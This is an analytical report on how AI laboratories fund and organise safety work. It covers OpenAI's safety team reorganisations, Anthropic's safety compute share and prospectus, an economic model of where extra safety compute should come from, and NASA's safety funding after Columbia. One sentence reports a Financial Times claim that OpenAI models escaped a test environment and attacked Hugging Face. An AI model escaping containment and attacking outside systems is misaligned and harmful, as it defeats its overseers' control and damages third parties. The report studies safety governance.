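In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team. The team's job was to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit everyone. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and then left OpenAI that summer. The other members moved elsewhere in the company.

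Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* describes these closures as part of OpenAI's gradual dismantling of its work on long-term risk. That is plausible, but the teams did different jobs. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment had advisory and explanatory roles. Neither was the company's main tester of models, so OpenAI lost internal critics more than evaluation capacity when it closed them.

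The July 2026 changes affected teams closer to evaluation work. In a memo that WIRED obtained, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The published accounts do not mention the safety teams losing any tasks.

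### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI had already reorganised Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, more than once since creating it in late 2023. In July 2024 the company reassigned the team's first head to work on AI reasoning. His successor had stepped down by April 2025, when a spokesperson said the work was now split among teams for model capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and was leading Preparedness by the summer.

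The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed the team at the end of July, shortly after its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin and ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin added the denial to the original article and acknowledged that it should have included a request for comment, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

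OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that the company has divided the work by subject, and they may be describing the same arrangement. OpenAI can call three leaders who report to the same person a team, and the Financial Times can reasonably say that a team is gone if its members now belong to other groups. An outsider would need to know whether the three leaders share staff and a budget, and whether anyone combines their findings into one assessment before a release. If someone does, the report of a disbanded team exaggerates the change, but otherwise OpenAI still has a team only in name.

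### Reallocation and forced cuts

OpenAI made these changes while its revenue was growing, so they were reallocations. They show that a safety team can lose its leaders or its compute, or stop being a separate team, even when the company's revenue is rising.

The team closures are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if it ran short of money. Reassigned staff found places because other teams were hiring or at least not shrinking. In a forced cut, those teams would be losing people too, and OpenAI would probably have to dismiss some staff it would now reassign. It might also release fewer models to save money, and so need less testing. The order in which OpenAI closed its teams therefore does not show which functions it would drop first under a forced cut.

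The refusals of compute more closely resemble a forced budget cut, because several groups were competing for the same scarce resource. However fast a company grows, it has a limited number of chips in any quarter, and a chip that is training a product cannot run a safety experiment at the same time. Superalignment lost that competition, but it was only one research team, and evaluators whose results managers need for a launch might have fared better.

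### Separate or distributed safety teams

Brockman defended the 2026 changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Specialists who work beside the people training a model can learn about a new ability early, while the training is still easy to change, whereas a central team may see the model only when it is nearly finished. Biological and cyber risks also require different expertise, so a single team would probably divide its work by subject anyway.

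In the memo, Chen gave speed as a reason, writing that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened. Handing each model to a separate department takes time, and managers in a hurry may be tempted to skip that step.

Superalignment's history also offers some support for integration. The team had its own name, an OpenAI co-founder as one of its leaders and a public pledge of compute, yet it could not get enough chips. A safety researcher inside a major training project can use that project's chips, but depends on its manager, who may want the chips and the researcher's time for something else.

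That dependence is the main argument for a separate function. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint is less concerned with how many safety leaders have left than with the new chain of command. The safety teams report to Glaese, and she reports to Chen, who is responsible for research. A safety leader who wants to delay a model may have to persuade superiors who also want to finish it. Chen's reason for the merger was shorter release cycles, but these also make such conflicts more frequent, which supports giving safety staff a manager outside research.

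A team that sees every result can also notice risks that separate specialists miss. Suppose a model is fairly good at breaking into networks and at working for days without help. The cyber specialist might judge that it could not complete a serious attack under normal supervision, and the autonomy specialist might find nothing alarming in long sessions of ordinary programming. Someone who compared the two findings would ask whether the model could carry out an attack by itself.

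Spreading safety staff across product teams also makes cuts harder to see. If a laboratory has twenty evaluators split evenly among four product teams and each team drops one, the laboratory has lost 20% of its evaluators without anyone deciding to cut evaluation. Cutting four people from a central team of twenty would take an open decision. But a single decision can also close a central team, as happened to Superalignment.

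A laboratory could move most of its safety specialists into the teams that build models and keep a small central group for risk analysis. In the hypothetical laboratory above, risk analysis costs 5 of the 100 units spent on safety and needs at least 4, so keeping the group would be cheap. Risk analysis is probably the function most likely to be lost by accident when managers divide a safety team, because each specialist covers one subject and nobody is assigned to combine their findings. The central group would need access to all the results and the right to raise objections with someone outside research.

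OpenAI has had a body that could do some of this, its Safety Advisory Group. In 2025 it made the group responsible for judging evaluations and deciding which safeguards a model needed. If the group still reviews every major model, the splitting up of Preparedness matters less than the press coverage suggests. However, the group's members are employees and may have to object to launches that their managers want.

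## Anthropic: how much compute goes to safety, and what should shrink first

OpenAI did not tell the senators what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Anthropic published a similar figure for itself in September 2026. The next month it filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares, which separates the compute it uses for paying customers from the rest. The two disclosures are enough for a rough estimate of safety's share. An economist also used numbers from them to examine whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from research on more capable models.

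### The sample week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic measured its compute use for the week of 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, and the share was about 12% for AI-driven research and development.

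Safety received 6% of all research compute, whether people or AI agents did the research, and 12% of the compute used for research that AI carried out. These figures measure different things, so the 12% does not show an increase from 6%, and adding them would be a mistake. If the total includes the AI-driven research, that research cannot have used much more than half of all research compute, because 12% of half is already 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research compute would have been about 4%.

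Anthropic calls both figures conservative. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, explains that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Some safety research also needs people more than chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, so safety's share of compute can understate the effort spent on it.

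Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the 6% figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week. A large training run starting that week would have lowered safety's share even if no safety team lost any compute. The figure also covers only research compute, so it probably excludes the monitoring of customers' traffic. Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, which would be more useful than a single reading because outsiders could see whether safety's share falls when chips are scarce.

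### Compute spending in the prospectus

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to break down the company's compute bill for the first half of the year. The figures for free access and for training, research and internal use are the outlet's estimates.

| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | Spending | Share |
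|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |
| Total | $8.95 billion | 100% |

Safety compute cost about $360 million in six months, or 4% of the whole bill, assuming that all of the $5.93 billion paid for AI research and that safety received 6% of it. This estimate is rough because some internal use is not research and the sample week fell just after the period the accounts cover.

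Anthropic does not appear to have published a better figure. It did not disclose its spending on safety research in the September draft of its prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It did tell investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. Gan, who worked from the company's registration statement, also had to take the safety figure from the July sample.

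In its prospectus, as quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it can switch between research, building models, serving customers and its own needs. It plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and according to Tom's Hardware it does not disclose how it decides the split. No part of such a pool is reserved for a particular use, so managers could give a safety team thousands of extra chips within days if a model behaved dangerously, and take them back just as quickly.

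Customers want more compute than Anthropic can supply, so each chip used in a safety experiment has a visible cost in lost sales. In the half-year, the company had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute. Safety teams have no comparable figure to support their budget requests.

### Staff moves and the pledge to pause

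Compute shares don't measure how a company assigns its staff. Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026, nearly 3% of a workforce that thezvi puts at about 5,300 in September. The effect on safety depends on how many went to each area, because reliability largely means keeping the service running, which customers would demand anyway. The company was also growing quickly, so its product teams could probably hire replacements. The same move in a shrinking company would be stronger evidence that managers put security first.

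The second test concerns Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its position in the prospectus is similar. thezvi reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company on its own initiative but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

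The old pledge gave safety functions some indirect protection from budget cuts. If a cut had left Anthropic without adequate safeguards, it would have had to stop development, so cutting safety would have delayed the next model. Anthropic can now keep developing in some of those circumstances. It had a reasonable argument for the change, since a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival takes the lead. But that argument is strongest when competition is fierce, which is also when managers are under the most pressure to move compute away from safety.

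Anthropic still sometimes accepts delays. It postponed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace. Managers made these decisions and could decide differently when money is short.

### Control after the listing

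The public will buy Class A shares, which have votes on ordinary matters. The seven founders jointly own a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary issue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't change that percentage. A founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing a say in how the founders vote. Public shareholders will have "zero voice" in running the company, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

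Investors therefore could not outvote the founders on safety research, whether to cut it for higher profits or to expand it.

Shareholders rarely vote on budgets, so control of the board probably matters more. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through its Class T shares, which carry no right to profits, although one of the seats is subject to more complicated rules. A board majority could insist on a minimum safety budget, but the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. Employees vote on special matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

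thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but regards it as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The distinction matters for budgets. Directors who are good at checking accounts and executives' conduct may not notice that evaluators have lost half their compute, particularly if the company plans compute as one pool.

The share classes determine who votes, but none carries a right to a given amount of safety spending. That spending depends on what at least four founders and the board continue to want. The founders could protect it more firmly by setting a minimum and requiring the Trust's consent to lower that minimum.

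### Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where a laboratory should find extra compute for safety. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed gives 50% of its compute to capability research (making models more powerful), 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses top human experts. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months.

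The pace of capability research is:

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the laboratory's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. F is the capability already reached, and φ(F) is how productive a model of that capability is as a researcher. Gan assumes this productivity rises tenfold over the period. The exponent ε determines how strongly the pace responds to compute, and Gan sets it at 0.5, which is a square root.

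For a given total compute and level of capability, halving the share of compute that goes to research slows research to about 71% of its former pace (the square root of one half). The next table applies Gan's equations to several shares.

| Research share of compute | Pace compared with a 50% share | Research finishes in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | Month 18 |
| 40% | 89% | Month 19.3 |
| 25% | 71% | Month 22.1 |
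| 12.5% | 50% | Month 26.6 |

Halving the share delays the finish by only 4.1 months because total compute keeps growing, which gives the slower laboratory more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. If total compute stayed constant, the delay would be about 7.5 months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and each addition reduces all later risk by the same proportion. Gan assumes that half the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory also learns by studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth.

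Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people to existing models for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the extra research time lowers risk more than the longer exposure raises it. Compute taken from capability research therefore reduces risk by about 25% more than the same amount taken from customers.

### Whether customers or research should pay

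That advantage isn't decisive, because slowing research also makes customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for the half of compute that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff period ends.

Gan therefore considers two cases for the compute that research releases. If customers can use all of it at once, their share rises to 95% when research finishes, so they lose a lot of service with every month of delay. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less by waiting. The table compares how much risk each source removes per unit of service customers lose.

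| Source of the extra safety compute | Customers can use all the released compute | Customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

The next increase in safety compute should come from customers' share if customers will be able to use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period, and from capability research if they will be able to use less. At 63.5%, the two sources are equally good. That figure is a forecast of what customers could use later, not a target for anyone's share today.

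These figures assume that a first increase in safety's share, from 5% to almost 15%, came out of customers' compute and cut their share to about 35%. Taking more from customers does greater harm as they have less left. In Gan's scenario, once the permitted loss of service exceeds about 30% of what customers would have received during the takeoff period, taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute freed by cutting research.

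The threshold also depends on how much compute research already uses. If research's share at full speed is above 64%, Gan finds that the compute for safety should come from research, no matter how much customers can use later, because taking a percentage point from research causes less delay when its share is large. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On that basis, Anthropic should get the compute for extra safety work by slowing capability research.

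That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 73% and 64% suggests. The 73% includes free users, as Gan acknowledges. Without them, Tom's Hardware's estimate is at least 66%, which still includes safety research and Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude. Removing 6% of that for safety alone would leave 62%, below the 64% at which the answer changes. Since 66% is a minimum, the true research share could still be above 64%. The share could also change quickly. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025.

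How much customers value extra compute is even harder to measure. Gan's main scenario again assumes a square root, this time with benefit growing as the square root of compute, so a customer with four times the compute gets twice the benefit. If the benefit levels off faster than that, research becomes the better source, and the available estimates of how customers respond to prices suggest that it does. But those estimates cover only short-run responses, and customers may find many more uses for cheap AI over several years.

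### Committing to a constant share

A regulator may have to set compute shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests this situation with 13 scenarios. In some, safety research is less productive than expected, or its findings lose value as models become stronger. In others, safety work also makes models more capable.

In the ten cases without that side effect, the best constant share the regulator can choose in advance leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a company to promise a fixed share instead of a fixed amount, as in the discussion of OpenAI's pledge.

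But Gan compares only constant shares, and a share that changes over time does considerably better. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 57.7% with the largest constant safety share that stays within the limit on lost customer services. If safety instead receives more than a third of all compute at the start and gradually less later, the probability falls to 51.0% with the same loss of services. Early findings protect against everything that follows, and early compute is less valuable to customers because models are weaker. A constant pledge is easier to audit, but in this scenario it leaves the probability of catastrophe nearly seven percentage points higher.

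### From Gan's model to a falling budget

The probabilities are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The main scenario starts from a 75% chance that people lose control of AI and assumes that a year's pause at the beginning would reduce it to 40%. Treating the 40% as the result of such a pause was Gan's own choice. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the threshold remains 63.5%, and the best customer-funded schedule reduces the risk to about 14%. The choice between customers and research therefore depends less on the assumed danger than the forecasts of catastrophe do.

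Gan also assumes that a single regulator chooses the allocation for a single laboratory, which has no aims of its own and carries out the decision. Gan represents competitors only by a rule that no advance may arrive more than 12 months late. Anthropic's managers, however, have to consider revenue, recruitment and how OpenAI will respond.

The model's biggest limitation for budget cuts is that Gan studies only how to raise safety compute. In the model, safety's share cannot fall below 5%, and total compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator decides. Managers who have to cut cannot use the 63.5% threshold, because it applies to decisions about raising safety compute.

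The research equation can still help them. Suppose a laboratory's compute falls from 100 units to 80, as in the earlier comparison of pledges, and its shares start at 50, 5 and 45. The next table uses Gan's square roots for both the pace of research and the value of services to customers.

| How the laboratory absorbs the loss | Research | Safety | Customers | Pace of research | Value to customers |
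|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cut | 40 | 4 | 36 | 89% | 89% |
| Safety kept whole, the others cut equally | 39.5 | 5 | 35.5 | 89% | 89% |
| Research gives up all 20 units | 30 | 5 | 45 | 77% | 100% |
| Customers give up all 20 units | 50 | 5 | 25 | 100% | 75% |

Protecting safety completely makes no difference to either percentage once they are rounded, so managers would gain very little from cutting it.

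Gan's formula for safety learning is less suitable for planning cuts. Under the formula, halving safety's usual share of compute would slow learning by only 15%, and removing all dedicated compute would slow it by half. The formula doesn't include a minimum level of compute for safety learning, so managers who relied on it would underestimate the damage from a deep cut.

When weighing research against customers, Gan counts the service customers would lose but not the money they would have paid. A laboratory short of cash that took compute from paying customers would lose income, which could lead to another cut. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, this loss could be large, though the nearly $7 of revenue per dollar is an average and the least profitable customers would bring in less.

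Capability research therefore seems the better place to start cutting. It is the largest of the three uses, a given percentage cut in its compute slows it by a smaller percentage, and fewer new models also mean less evaluation. Managers would object that new models bring in the next year's customers. Anthropic tells investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. Cutting research first protects this year's revenue at some risk to next year's, and the risk grows if rivals do not slow down too.

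The answer is different if revenue has fallen because customers left. The chips that served them would be idle, and safety teams could use them without displacing other work. The laboratory might also be unable to return them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier draft of the prospectus, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade. About 80% of that, or more than $400 billion, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

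Contracts like these make spending on chips hard to cut, so salaries become one of the easier places to save. A safety team could then have plenty of compute but too few researchers to use it, and a pledge of compute would not prevent this. A laboratory with Anthropic's contracts would need a minimum for safety staff as well as for chips.

### Proposed minimum shares

The AI Futures Project wants rules that would reserve a minimum share of compute for customers and another for safety research. According to Gan, its proposal also requires the safety research to be transparent, limits which models a lab may use for research, and sets a monthly ceiling on risk.

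Together, the two minimums would cap capability research. In an invented example, if customers had to receive at least 40% of compute and safety at least 10%, capability research could use no more than half. The laboratory could sell more compute to customers, so the cap would not force it to leave chips idle. But safety's minimum would shrink if total compute fell in a downturn, because it is a fixed share.

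Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of how far a laboratory might shift compute away from capability research. Without a deliberate slowdown, capability research takes 66% of compute. With one, it takes 20% and customers receive 51%, which leaves 29% for everything else, including safety. The think tank IFP prefers a conditional version. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A laboratory would face incentives to move resources to customers, new applications or safety only if it crossed a threshold.

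According to Gan, Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that share, although it measures compute rather than money.

### Deciding what counts as safety research

How well a minimum share of compute protects safety research depends on how that research is defined. Gan cites evidence that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but safety and capability research are harder to separate because they use the same chips and models, and sometimes the same experiments. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do harm and also easier to sell.

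Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of compute for research, of which 4 serve only safety, 88 serve only capability and 8 serve both equally. Anthropic's rule would count the shared work as capability, so safety's share would be 4%. Splitting the shared work equally would raise the share to 8%, and counting all of it as safety would raise the share to 12%. If a law required 10%, the laboratory could comply by counting all the shared work as safety, without running any new experiments.

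Anthropic chose a strict definition when it was publishing a figure voluntarily, but a minimum would give every laboratory a reason to prefer a looser definition. Managers could also relabel borderline projects as safety work during a budget round, so that safety's share looked steady while the work that served only safety shrank.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the chip-hours each workload uses, along with details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the data. The companies would use these records to calculate how much compute went to capability research and how much to other work, then publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit its loopholes. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures, even under that pressure.

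If that means an error of six percentage points of a laboratory's compute, it is tolerable for checking whether capability research has fallen from 66% to 20%. It would be too large for checking a 5% minimum for safety, because a company could report 5% and have spent almost nothing. Auditors may therefore find it easier to enforce a maximum for capability research than a minimum for safety.

Gan's results give another reason to examine the overlap. If safety work also advances capability and customers can use all the released compute, a constant share chosen in advance can leave the risk of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Knowing about the overlap would remove that loss, but knowing only whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

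Counting only work that serves no other purpose would close the loophole, but it could distort the research. Some of the most useful safety methods may also improve models, and a laboratory that received no credit for them might spend its minimum on less useful projects that are easier to label as safety. Auditors could instead record shared work as a separate category. A company might, for example, report 4% for safety, 8% for shared work and 88% for capability, and a sudden move of projects between categories during a budget round would be visible.

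## NASA after the Columbia accident: separate money for safety engineering

A safety team that draws on a shared pool of compute depends on whoever divides the pool. Safety engineers on NASA's Space Shuttle programme similarly depended on money from the programme whose work they checked. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up about 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that depending on the programme for money had helped keep safety staff silent. It recommended that a new engineering authority, funded by NASA headquarters, take control of the Shuttle's technical rules.

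### The Shuttle's budget and staff in the 1990s

*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the Columbia accident report, describes how the Shuttle programme's budget shrank over the previous decade. The White House requested $4.13 billion for the Shuttle in fiscal 1993 and $3.21 billion in fiscal 2003. The programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power, while NASA as a whole lost 13%. Over the same period, the ageing vehicles needed more maintenance.

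A budget rule made the Shuttle's position worse. In 1994 the Office of Management and Budget told NASA to pay for any cost overruns on the International Space Station from within the human space flight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large programme. Between fiscal 1997 and 2000, NASA and Congress moved about $300 million from the Shuttle to the station. The rule protected NASA's other programmes but left the Shuttle to absorb the overruns.

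NASA's leaders could not easily close a space centre, because contractors and members of Congress resisted. They cut the Shuttle workforce instead.

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1997 | 2002 | Change, 1993 to 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 17,281 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA employees at headquarters (included above) | 120 | 20 | 12 | −90% |
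| Total | 30,091 | 19,476 | 17,462 | −42% |

The early cuts may have done little damage. Levine thought an agency could absorb a 15% reduction over three years through equal cuts. Shuttle operating costs fell by more than that, 21% between 1991 and 1994, but a 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration attributed most of the savings to greater efficiency. NASA then decided it could remove another 5,900 people without compromising safety. By early 2000, internal and outside studies had found that five years of buyouts and downsizing had left the staff overworked and with the wrong mix of skills. NASA ended the downsizing early and began hiring several hundred people at its human space flight centres.

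In 1996 NASA also combined many of its Shuttle contracts into one with a single company, United Space Alliance, which took over many safety inspections. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, a government team and a contractor's team had checked each other's work. José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton in 1995 that removing these checks to save money was the biggest threat to crews since the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

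Kennedy later cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80%, according to *A Look Ahead* (2003), another part of the Board's report. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama cut them from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002, and its contractors' inspections fell from 821,000 to 461,000. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors recorded 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections. The Board considered this rate implausibly low, and witnesses told it that managers at Kennedy discouraged rejections, a problem that a count of completed inspections would not have revealed.

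### How the programme paid its own checkers

Each NASA centre had a safety organisation from which programmes bought services, so a manager who was short of money could order less checking. The safety organisation had to guess how much work its customers would want. It also had reason not to upset them, since in the Board's words the programmes sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them".

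The reporting lines had a similar flaw. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at important points in the safety process. Before each launch, he ran a review in which he had to assess his own activities independently. The Shuttle programme manager was responsible for the vehicle's overall safety but had only one person on the programme's safety staff.

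Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. In meetings, they could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

NASA had received several warnings about this arrangement. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding still depended on the programmes they oversaw. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, called for an independent safety office with its own workforce and direct authority across the agency. NASA set up an office at headquarters but did not give it that authority, and programmes and centres still funded safety work elsewhere. In 1990 GAO recommended central funding because the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA had not adopted central funding when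 Columbia was lost.

### How much the budget contributed

The physical cause of the accident was a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank after lift-off and broke through the orbiter's heat protection. The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Warwick that the organisational cause was NASA's loss of "its system of checks and balances". The Board's formal statement describes managers who relied on past success instead of testing, barriers that kept safety information from reaching them, and an informal chain of command outside the agency's rules.

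That statement also lists "years of resource constraints" among the roots of the organisational cause, alongside schedule pressure and the compromises NASA made to get the Shuttle approved. The budget therefore helped shape the conditions in which managers made their decisions. A month before the report came out, Pianin (2003) wrote in *Panelist Faults NASA Cutbacks* that the Board had found no evidence that the cuts led directly to the accident. In *History As Cause* (2003), the Board said the constraints had contributed to both Shuttle accidents and told the White House and Congress to recognise their own part.

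The fall in inspections was not one of the causes of the accident. The Board called the weaknesses in maintenance and quality assurance "unrelated to the Columbia accident", but thought they could contribute to a later one.

The loss of experienced staff came closer to affecting the flight. Boeing had recently moved responsibility for analysing debris strikes from California to Houston. In October 2002, NASA had predicted that moving Boeing's work would increase risk because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. During Columbia's flight, the Houston engineers used a damage-prediction tool on debris 400 times larger than it was designed for. They did not ask their more experienced colleagues in California for help, and safety staff did not step in.

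Shuttle managers also refused a request for images of the damage, so engineers lacked the evidence they needed when they tried to prove that the crew was in danger. More money might have kept some experienced people in their jobs, but it would not have given safety staff the right to order those images.

### Recommendation 7.5-1

The Shuttle programme had to keep to a budget and a launch schedule, and it also controlled waivers, which gave permission to fly hardware that did not meet a technical requirement. NASA listed 4,222 Shuttle items whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

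In recommendation 7.5-1, the Board proposed giving that control to an independent Technical Engineering Authority. The authority would write and maintain the technical standards for the whole Shuttle, and only it could waive them. It would own the failure analyses and hazard reports, look for trends and for dangers that arise when several systems interact, and independently verify that each vehicle was ready for launch. It would also approve the terms for recertifying the ageing fleet. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule.

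The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies. Over 22 years, managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue. One of NASA's main problem databases included a foam strike only if someone had declared it an anomaly, so the record understated how often foam hit the orbiter.

Under Recommendation 7.5-2, the safety office at headquarters would get its own resources and direct control of all the Shuttle's safety staff. The technical authority would set the conditions for flight, and the safety office would check that people followed them.

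The proposal drew on the US Navy's reactor programme, which had more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. The Board also studied the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These records do not show how much separate funding contributed, because the Navy programme also had intensive training and a director who served for at least eight years, and the commercial rockets may have differed in design and age.

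The Board required NASA to produce a detailed plan for the authority before flying again, but not to have set it up by then. NASA then had to report its progress to Congress every year as part of the budget review. The Board expected NASA's vigilance to fade along with memories of the accident, and wanted changes that would outlast that vigilance.

### What NASA built

In 2003 NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which carries out independent tests and analyses of difficult technical problems. Headquarters pays for it, so programme managers don't have to buy its help out of their own budgets. The center can support an engineer who doubts a programme's analysis, but it only advises, and the programme still makes the decision.

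NASA first gave the new technical authority to the agency's chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers with written warrants for particular subjects. From 2006 it moved most of this authority to the engineering organisations at its centres. The later system has three branches, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and crew health. Those who hold the authority are paid from outside the programmes they check, and a dispute with a programme manager can go up to NASA's administrator. This keeps their funding separate, as the Board wanted, but people closer to the work make most of the decisions.

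Some of the reviewers who assessed NASA's return to flight doubted that its habits had changed. In a report reproduced by SpaceRef, they praised progress on individual recommendations but called the organisational and behavioural problems "still pervasive" in human spaceflight.

The Shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because the Shuttle had also flown 87 missions safely between the two accidents. The programme had lost two vehicles in 113 missions through Columbia's last flight. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three even if NASA had changed nothing.

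The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire, still reviews NASA. Its report for 2025, released on 25 February 2026, describes staff losses, unstable budgets, technical authority and the way NASA buys spacecraft as connected problems, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. The panel fears that NASA is losing the technical oversight it needs for its Artemis moon missions and the space station's last years.

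The panel also acknowledged progress in preparing Artemis II. According to NASA, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, welcomed the report and said independent assessments "will make NASA better".

The panel's warning shows that, even with the reforms, NASA can protect the salary of the person who grants waivers and still lose the engineers that person consults. Its growing use of commercial services adds to the problem, as the 1996 contract did, because the company that builds and runs a vehicle knows more about it than the agency overseeing it.

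### The limits of separate money

A separate budget stops a programme manager from taking money from safety to cover an overrun, but it doesn't protect that money from headquarters, which was the source of much of the pressure for savings in the 1990s. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator from 1992 to 2001, led most of the downsizing. According to the Board, in 1994 he called warnings that budget cuts would make the Shuttle less safe "a bunch of crap". If headquarters had funded the safety engineers directly, Goldin would have controlled their budget.

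Headquarters can also undo a reform. After Challenger, NASA moved management of the Shuttle from Johnson to headquarters so that problems would reach senior officials. In 1996 Goldin moved it back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that this would restore the flawed pre-Challenger structure, and he resigned when Goldin went ahead.

Congress can reduce NASA's whole budget, including any protected part. Yearly progress reports would help members of Congress notice a cut to the technical authority, but those members could still vote for it.

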